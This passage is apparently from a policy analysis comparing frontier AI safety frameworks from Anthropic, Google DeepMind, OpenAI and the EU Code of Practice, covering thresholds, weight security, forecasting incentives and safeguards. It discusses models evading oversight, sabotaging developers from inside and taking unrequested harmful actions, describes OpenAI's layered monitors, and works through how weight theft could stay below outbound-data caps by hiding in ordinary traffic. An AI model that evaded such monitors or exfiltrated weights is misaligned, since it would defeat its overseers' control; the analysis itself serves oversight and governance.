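Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report and dropped the company's implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the new version also replaced the two AI research levels with a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic had previously used this as its working definition of the higher level, so the policy no longer includes the lower level, which was based on an entry-level researcher.

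Anthropic also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case. It now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" about safety at the new threshold, but doesn't commit to making one if others don't. At that threshold, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims it describes as non-binding. A separate threshold covers "high-stakes sabotage" by models with wide access to sensitive systems. Anthropic promises to describe such a model's abilities and Anthropic's own monitoring.

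The timing looks bad, because Anthropic removed the lower threshold just after saying that models in the near future would very probably be able to cross it. The effort of writing the document is very unlikely to be the reason for the removal, since Anthropic was already writing it for every stronger model. But the change did relieve Anthropic of the duty to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

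In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy page that the new threshold refers to a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities advance. Readers could also have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Under that reading, Opus 4.6 might already have been close to the threshold, because the median estimate among the 16 employees surveyed was that the model had doubled their own productivity, though these were rough personal estimates. Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

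### What Anthropic publishes now

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The schedule no longer depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Anthropic can't avoid writing a report by judging a model leniently. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models and any internal models it thinks pose significant extra risk. The February 2026 report includes the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6 as one section and extends it to other models, including a version that refuses fewer requests.

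However, a report need not conclude that the risk is acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could describe the industry's overall risk as unacceptably high and release a model anyway. They also note that Anthropic decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if Anthropic has redacted the report significantly and the model is "highly capable", a very demanding standard. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

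Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and the provisions for external review. Anthropic also still publishes system cards for individual models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, covers automated AI research, high-stakes misalignment, and chemical and biological weapons.

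## Planning duties in Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic voluntarily practised writing its affirmative case, and later dropped its promise to write one. A rule requiring developers to prepare before a model reaches a threshold would make it harder to stay unprepared on purpose. Google DeepMind's framework has such a rule, as does the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign. Both mostly require a plan before the threshold, and finished safeguards only when a model reaches it.

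### Google DeepMind's response plans

Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models often enough to have warning before any of them reached a Critical Capability Level. The warning comes from "alert thresholds", which are set below the critical level based on test results, expert judgement and other information. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The warning period is therefore meant to be about as long as the gap between assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

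When a model sets off an alert, the company estimates how close the model is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans will focus on applying safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that every new model sets off no longer gives useful warning. It also lets the company avoid an unwelcome warning without changing the critical level, which outsiders are more likely to watch.

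The framework is more specific about protecting model weights than about preventing misuse. It recommends a security level for each critical level, so a security team can start building towards these now. The security levels are based on RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the most capable states). For misuse of a model in weapons, hacking or manipulation, the framework recommends SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

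For deployment safeguards, the framework describes only a process. Staff develop safeguards, test them, assess the remaining risk and submit the result to an internal body, with a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, and may choose them when a model reaches a critical level. A response plan could therefore leave the choice of safeguards until then. The company may do more in practice, since Google DeepMind (2025) said it continues to apply safeguards before models reach critical levels.

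In 2024, Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might reach the thresholds in its early-warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready, and it listed pausing deployment or development among its responses. Its current rules on response plans don't include that promise. Instead, Google DeepMind lists conditions for accepting a model's risk. If a model has reached a misuse level, the company can't release it externally until an internal body accepts the remaining risk, so missing deployment safeguards should still delay a launch, but they don't stop internal use or further development.

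Google DeepMind also makes weight security a condition for further development, but it can accept less than the recommended level, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. It argues that such protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, which is a fair point when thieves could steal the same capability from another developer. But if every developer reasoned this way, none would have to improve first, and a company could meet the condition without building anything.

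The 2026 version also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for less severe harm. One covers models that create a material risk of weapons attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches it needs safeguards and an internal risk review before external release, though not a safety case. This requirement may lead to more early preparation than the response plan, because the company must have a working version of its weapons safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

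Google DeepMind can also move a threshold down into this lighter category. The new tracked level for stealth, a model's ability to get around basic oversight, is worded almost the same as a level that the company classed as critical in 2025. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the tracked levels an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

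### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind published the safety results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several hypotheses in parallel. The company had run its full set of tests because the model differed so much from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the new model triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the critical level above that alert if it could give a poorly resourced attacker significant help with scientific protocols, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties.

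Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of relevant biology and chemistry. Its written answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they didn't consistently get through all the difficult steps of an attack. Eight internal and seven external experts then worked through what an attacker would need, and estimated how much the model would improve the chances of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of the process. Their judgement and the model's general ability were the main reasons for declaring the alert.

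Outside testers found that the model gave some usable technical help but also made errors only an expert would notice. Google DeepMind concluded that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It put safeguards in place because it couldn't rule out that possibility, as Anthropic had done in May and OpenAI in July.

The company had already aligned its weight security with SL2, the level its framework then required for this threshold, so declaring the alert created no new security work. Some protections against hacking were also in place, because the company had added safeguards and tested more often after Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert. Deep Think set off the same alert but solved only four of the 12 hardest problems in one set of hacking challenges, and the company judged it below the critical level.

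Against weapons misuse, Google DeepMind listed these measures:

- changes to the model and the surrounding system that stop it from giving dangerous answers, combined with limits on how much people can use it
- an automated review of past use, which passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, including weapons experts
- restrictions on abusive accounts, or their closure
- continuing attempts by red teams to get past the safeguards

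The company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case based on these measures before the launch. The model card describes them as "additional" in one place and "planned" in another, so they went beyond the usual protections but may have been designed before the alert. Google DeepMind didn't say when the alert went off or how long the safeguards took to build, so outsiders can't tell whether early preparation prevented a delay or whether Deep Think's launch had to wait for the safeguards. Anthropic's case is better evidence on this point because the company documented its early work publicly as it went.

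The safeguards' effect on the model's usefulness is also unclear. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. But Google DeepMind measured this under its general content policies and didn't say whether the weapons safeguards had contributed.

The alert made it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because the company could switch on safeguards without announcing that its model had crossed the critical level. However, the process set no deadline for determining whether the model had crossed it, and the model card's entry for the critical level was "more evaluation needed".

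### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The drafters of its Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under these duties. One of them, Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, has put the full text online. A company that signs this chapter takes on five duties that bear on early preparation:

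- Risk tiers: it must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. This is compulsory for four dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- Safeguards for each tier: it must describe, at a high level, the safety and security measures it would need once a model reaches each tier.
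- Forecasts: it must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.
- A safety margin: when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and for safeguards that attackers get around.
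- Staged security: it must set a security goal that takes account of the current and expected capabilities of its models, and may introduce the measures in stages as those capabilities grow.

The compulsory tiers would prevent a gap like the missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy, but a signatory might meet the requirement in a document separate from its public policy.

A company only has to describe the safeguards for the next tier in writing, and "high-level" allows the description to be vague. The rule on staging lets companies spread security work over time. If a company matched its security exactly to its current models, it would be late for each new one, because good protection for model weights takes so long to build. The reference to expected capabilities is supposed to prevent this, so its effect depends largely on whether the company's expectations are honest.

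The Code goes beyond planning in one place. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable", it must also take appropriate measures before proceeding. The Code doesn't define "soon". On a strict reading, a company that expects to cross a tier within months can't proceed until it has the safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, while on a lenient reading it needs only a credible programme of work.

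Signatories must also assess, at least every 12 months, whether their framework suits the models they expect to develop over the coming year, and identify any safeguards they need to stay in compliance. Before releasing a model, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that covers their development plans for the next six months, how their future models may differ and which new safeguards they intend to add. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The Code treats their statements about the future as "subject to change", so the AI Office can't treat them as binding.

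### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

The legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could enforce them for new models a year later, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Google DeepMind published Deep Think's model card the day before the duties took effect.

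The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against new models since August 2026, but the Code remains voluntary. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, though not conclusive proof of it, and companies that haven't signed must show compliance another way. A bad forecast is therefore not automatically a breach of the law, but it could weaken a signatory's claim to have followed the Code.

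Outsiders will have trouble judging the forecasts because signatories need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where the risks make that necessary. Signatories must give the AI Office the full frameworks within five business days of approving them, but the office may have trouble judging the forecasts too. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the experts who led the drafting warned in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a technical foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people.

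### The incentive to forecast late

A company without safeguards has an incentive to forecast that it will reach the next tier far in the future. If it predicts that it will reach the tier soon, it may have to act immediately under the rule on foreseeable risks, and the AI Office may ask why the safeguards aren't finished. The forecast would also be written evidence that the company foresaw the danger. A distant date avoids these problems, and the company only has to give plausible reasons for it.

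The duty to forecast therefore moves the incentive for avoidance to an earlier decision, the forecast itself. A company that already has inexpensive safeguards loses little by predicting an early crossing, while an unprepared one benefits from predicting that its models will improve slowly. This is an inference from the rules, not an observed pattern. But public forecasts can trail private expectations. OpenAI had begun work on the safeguards long before it warned about models with High capability in biology.

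A forecast that is too late can eventually be checked against what happens, unlike a lenient interpretation of a test. If a company predicts that it will reach a tier in 2029 and a model reaches it in 2027, the AI Office can compare that with the forecast it has on file. However, the company itself usually decides whether the model has reached the tier. It can make a late forecast appear correct by interpreting its tests leniently, and it has an extra reason to do so once it has given the regulator a later date.

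A single date also omits what matters most for preparation, the chance that the next model will cross the threshold. In the worked example, building safeguards early paid off if that chance was above about 5 percent. A company might sincerely expect to reach a tier in two years and still see a 10 percent chance that its next model will get there. Waiting would then have an expected cost of $220 million, compared with $110 million for building early. A probability distribution would show this chance, but the Code also accepts date ranges. The AI Office could reduce the room for late forecasts by asking for the probability that each planned model will cross, and by expecting work on safeguards to begin once that probability passes a fixed level.

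The Code also allows signatories to use forecasts and surveys that they produce with other companies. A shared forecast would make it easier to notice when one company's own forecast is unusually late, although the group could also agree on a date that suits all its members. A company's past forecasting errors would be a better check. Under the Code, safety margins should already take into account the historical accuracy of similar risk assessments. If the AI Office applied the same principle to forecasts, a company whose models had repeatedly crossed thresholds earlier than it predicted would have to leave a wider margin for its next model.

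## Anthropic's model-weight security at its third safety level

The Code of Practice lets companies build up their weight security in stages. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its misuse classifiers were ready but its weight security was only partly finished. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement, and critics suspected it of fitting the requirement to the security it already had.

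### What the standard required

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can exploit previously unknown software flaws.

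To show it met the standard, Anthropic had to work out how a thief might reach the weights, adopt recognised security practices, plan audits, and explain how partners such as cloud companies would protect any weights they held. It expected the work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

The policy gave Anthropic a reason to start early by setting a checkpoint below the main thresholds. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic aimed to have met the security standard or come close by then.

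Failing to meet the security standard would have had more serious consequences than lacking classifiers. If Anthropic could neither provide ASL-3 security for a model that needed it nor find an equally strong interim measure, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Without classifiers, Anthropic would have had to restrict the use of Opus 4, but it could still have trained a successor.

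### The new controls

Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It had considered six routes to the weights: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, accounts with limited access that an attacker might expand, and the copying of data out of the company. Four kinds of control stood out:

- Approval by a second person: an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's authorisation. The permission expires automatically.
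- Approved-software lists: company devices run only programs on a list, which blocks simpler kinds of malware.
- Stricter code review: changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviewers and a cryptographic signature that shows who made them.
- Limits on outgoing data: the secure systems that hold the weights can send out only so much data in a given time.

The first three are established practice at security-conscious organisations, and Anthropic publicly discussed second-person approval as early as July 2023. It described the data limits as more experimental and called its first version of them "preliminary".

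About 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the bottom of the range the company had expected. A year earlier, it had said that around 8 percent worked in security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow. The two figures may not count the same jobs, and a fast-growing company can hire many security staff while their share falls.

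Anthropic was also still trying to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Outside auditors had examined an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hired people to attack its systems but published no results from those attacks. For its classifiers, by contrast, it had published the hours testers spent and the jailbreaks they found. Some secrecy is reasonable because details could help a thief, but it leaves outsiders with no evidence of how well the listed measures work.

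### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data uses the size of the weights against the thief. A password can leave a company in an instant under any cap, but a large file takes time:

time to copy = size of the file / rate at which data can leave

Anthropic publishes neither the size of its weights nor its caps, so these figures are illustrative. This example assumes that the weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and that the company's monitoring has a 20 percent chance of noticing the theft on each full day it continues.

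| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Chance of noticing before the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 2% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 19% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 87% |

The monitoring is equally good in every row, and the rows differ only in how much time it has to work. Without monitoring, the cap delays the theft but does not prevent it.

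The cap has to apply to the total traffic leaving the protected systems, because a thief with ten separately capped connections could copy the file ten times as fast. A thief could also stay below the cap and hide the theft in ordinary traffic, such as Claude's answers to customers. At 5 megabits per second the copy would take 18.5 days, but the extra traffic might be hard to notice. Network limits don't stop someone from walking out with a storage device, which is one reason the standard also covers offices and staff.

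Anthropic expected to tighten its caps on outbound data until even an attacker who had already broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. The caps were not yet that tight in May 2025, but work on them had already helped the company learn what data its systems were sending and where. Anthropic also saw the caps as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

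### The change of scope in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in effect from 31 March, promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic had used the same wording since October 2024.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May, promised controls only against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time, whatever their skill. Until then, the policy had presumably covered an engineer who could request temporary access and had no ties to any government. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May.

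Anthropic gave its reasons on the last page of the new version. It worried about a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people get an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. At the lower threshold for AI research, the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

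The day after the launch, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He guessed that a high proportion of technical staff might have access to systems that process weights. Criminal groups often hack an employee and use that person's access, so he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against them without being protected against its own staff.

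He also disputed the reasons, arguing that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial purposes and let it spread, after which anyone could use it to make weapons. A model that could replace a junior researcher would help a less careful developer that stole it. And because ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, it must protect models considerably more capable than the first model that requires it.

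His point about hacked employees is weaker than it looks, because requiring a second person's approval makes a single stolen account much less useful, regardless of the policy on insiders. His point about spread is stronger, because Anthropic's argument depends on a thief keeping the model private. A thief who published it would give more people unguarded access than a jailbreak could, and Anthropic could not undo the damage.

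### Whether Anthropic cut the requirement to fit

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new requirement but not the old one, in which case the company might have been violating its own policy before the change. He acknowledged other possibilities, such as Anthropic having met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. He thought a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 was not very dangerous in itself, and he credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its changes. He also considered other companies' security commitments worse.

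The timing supports the critics. Anthropic's reasons rest on the weapons and research thresholds, which were both already in version 2.1. The company could have made the same argument on 31 March, when it revised the policy and left the insider rule unchanged. It reconsidered within the next six weeks, and the obvious explanation is that a model that would need the standard was approaching.

Karnofsky's later account also supports them. He recalls that some staff thought the company was aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic for the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard had never covered such people. If the wording was unclear inside the company, the change might have been a sincere clarification, but it adopted the less demanding interpretation.

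Suppose Anthropic had needed ten more weeks to meet the wider standard. At the worked example's $200 million a week, waiting would have cost $2 billion, while adding a footnote drew some criticism. These illustrative figures suggest a motive but don't prove that Anthropic acted on it. An Anthropic spokesperson, defending a different policy change, told Obsolete that the company has a defined process in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process makes a careless change less likely, but the people who run it also bear the cost of a delay. The journalist behind Obsolete called the insider change a more significant retreat than the one he had reported.

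The avoidance incentive seems to have worked differently here than in the earlier cases. Anthropic didn't understate what Opus 4 could do, and it activated ASL-3 without proof that the model needed it. If the critics are right, Anthropic made that cautious decision easier by lowering its security requirements.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic also runs its models on cloud companies' machines, and in November 2025 the new wording led to a second dispute. Habryka, the founder of the company that runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* (2025) that executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could give their staff physical access to computers that hold Claude's weights. All three companies have a commercial interest in a competitor's model, and the standard commits Anthropic to protecting against corporate espionage teams.

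Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. He later said that the May change had addressed the concern. Karnofsky said that such a theft was outside the policy's scope because a partner's employees can be insiders too. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He understood Karnofsky's definition to exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers expected.

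Karnofsky disagreed with that count, since he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights. But the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone who can log in to those machines. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way, and said he would push for a clarification. His impression was that Anthropic met the standard, including against partners' staff who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, though he said the decision wasn't his.

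Neither man thought such a theft likely. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he thought Anthropic's security promises had been unrealistically aggressive from the start. His complaint was that readers couldn't tell what Anthropic had promised. Early preparation is also harder when a company's own staff disagree about who the standard covers, because the company can hardly tell how far it is from meeting it.

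Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, it still commits to maintaining at least those protections, including the security controls, at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

### Why security takes longer to prepare than a filter

Security changes how nearly everyone at Anthropic works, whereas a classifier sits between the users and the model, and Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks. Approved-software lists affect anyone who wants to install a program, code review slows engineers, and researchers have to ask for access to the weights. Before Anthropic can cap outgoing data, it has to know which systems legitimately send large amounts of it. Each new control also interrupts some legitimate work, so staff ask for exceptions,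 and each exception leaves a gap that someone must later close. Anthropic tried to limit the slowdown by having Claude help review routine code changes.

Anthropic also can't easily strengthen security for just one model. It put classifiers on Opus 4 and left them off Sonnet 4, but the same employees, laptops, accounts and code serve both models. As an exception, its policy allowed it to store a model's weights on an isolated network built for that purpose as an interim measure. That might work for a model awaiting release, but a model on sale has to run on many machines, some of which belong to partners.

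Security must also be ready earlier, because a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, while customers can't misuse the model before its release. A developer that first looked at its weight security when a model was finished could easily need longer than the 19 weeks that were enough to keep an unprepared developer quiet in the worked example.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security a mixture of success and failure. The ASL-3 target led Anthropic to build security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated the work on a few measures that seemed especially important for protecting weights, above all the limits on outgoing data. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but open to debate.

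He worries that this attention took effort away from ordinary security, the many small improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attack. He also isn't sure that model weights were the best thing to protect first, and he takes some responsibility for having emphasised them.

He concludes that a target works best if it is ambitious but achievable. The goal of stopping skilled employees with authorised access was ambitious, but Anthropic could not reasonably have met it in time. The narrower goal was achievable but not very ambitious, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without the limits on outgoing data. If so, those limits, the company's most distinctive security measure, went beyond what its revised policy required, and the revision left Anthropic free to loosen them.

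## GPT-6 Astra and safeguards for the Critical level

Anthropic had at least written down what its third safety level required before Claude Opus 4 arrived, but OpenAI had not written down the requirements for Critical, the higher of its two levels, when its model GPT-6 Astra approached that level in August 2026. Within about four weeks, OpenAI worked out which safeguards it needed and judged that it had them. It classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

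### What the framework required

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High covers models that make known kinds of attack easier or more common, while Critical covers models that introduce new kinds of danger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

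OpenAI described the safeguards for High in an appendix, with examples of each type of protection and a list of required security practices. It wrote no such list for Critical. For cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, its only guideline at that level was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Sixteen months later, it was still promising an update, although it already suspected that Astra had reached Critical.

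OpenAI had therefore committed to stop work, but only until it specified the safeguards. It didn't have to build them first. Another passage partly compensates by requiring adequate safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI could thus resume work once it had written a standard and judged that its safeguards met it. A company in a hurry can write a standard in days, and it will be tempted to write one it can meet quickly.

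The framework also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to disclose the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI didn't rely on this clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

### From 7 August to 3 September

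OpenAI tested Astra in the first days of August and concluded on the night of the 6th that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it was introducing stricter security for its most capable models, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on tools and network access, and stronger encryption of model weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the pause could delay the model's release and that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House.

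This was less than the halt described in the framework, because Astra work that met the new controls continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical while the company worked out further safeguards. OpenAI could defend the partial pause by saying it had not found Astra to be Critical but had been unable to rule it out. But in February it had treated the same kind of uncertainty as enough for High, and the framework also requires safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI could also argue that the new controls were the missing specification of Critical safeguards. That is more plausible, though on 7 August OpenAI was still putting the controls in place and had not described them as a standard.

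On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models and checked their behaviour. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

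OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level.

Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

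OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but withheld its strongest cyber functions from most customers. If it had declared the model Critical on 7 August, its own rule would have required it to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards. By 1 September it had specified them, the large run had resumed and the release was nearly ready, so declaring the model Critical at that point did not stop the run or the release.

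### Safeguards from the High level, and new ones

OpenAI already had safeguards to build on. Since February it had used refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access to protect models at the High level in cybersecurity, and had strengthened these safeguards with each launch. For GPT-5.6 it had added detectors that read the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. It also monitored its own coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools.

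It strengthened the protections against misuse in three ways:

- Refusals: new training methods raised the share of disallowed requests that the model refused in a set of jailbreak tests to 91.5 percent, from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Risky accounts: Astra refuses a wider range of questionable cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.
- Longer context: for high-risk users, the monitoring also looks across conversations, which makes it harder to hide an attack by dividing it into small requests.

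The last of these addresses a weakness that OpenAI had admitted in February, when it said it had studied such divided attacks too little.

Most of the new work addressed the other danger, a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI isolated the environments in which models run code, cut risky work off from the internet, encrypted saved copies of Astra, and introduced a test of the model's behaviour that could block its internal use. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

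In the first stage of this monitoring, detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For customers, a similar system can stop Astra automatically.

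Much of what OpenAI built in August addresses the Midas Project's complaint that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI might have had much less to do in August if it had accepted the stricter reading of its own rule in February.

### Access to the strongest cyber functions

OpenAI restricted access to a minority of Astra's capabilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

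A developer that can separate a model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones can withhold the dangerous ones and sell the rest, without inventing a new safeguard. Crossing a threshold then costs it only the income from the withheld part, whereas the worked example assumed that the whole model had to wait. With most of the model on sale, the developer has less reason to deny that it has crossed the threshold.

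But restricting access does not protect the weights from theft. OpenAI also acknowledged to reporters that the restrictions would keep some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

On 5 November, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI introduced a dedicated cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to the list of posts on its *Safety* page. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, OpenAI planned to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

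### False alarms and computing costs

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If it stops a task in software that uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task ends. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it eventually wants.

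Wrong refusals from OpenAI's biology safeguards mostly affected specialists. A monitor for unauthorised actions also catches people who have no interest in weapons or hacking but leave an agent to work for hours. These are among the customers most likely to pay for a model like Astra, so even a modest number of false alarms could be expensive for OpenAI. When it announced the safeguards, OpenAI did not say how often false alarms happen.

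The monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, although this varies widely between tasks. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI may not be able to reduce this computing as sharply as Anthropic did for its classifiers, because OpenAI's system already begins with the kind of low-compute internal screen that saved Anthropic the most. Part of the remaining computing goes to reading long records of reasoning and actions.

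### How well the safeguards work

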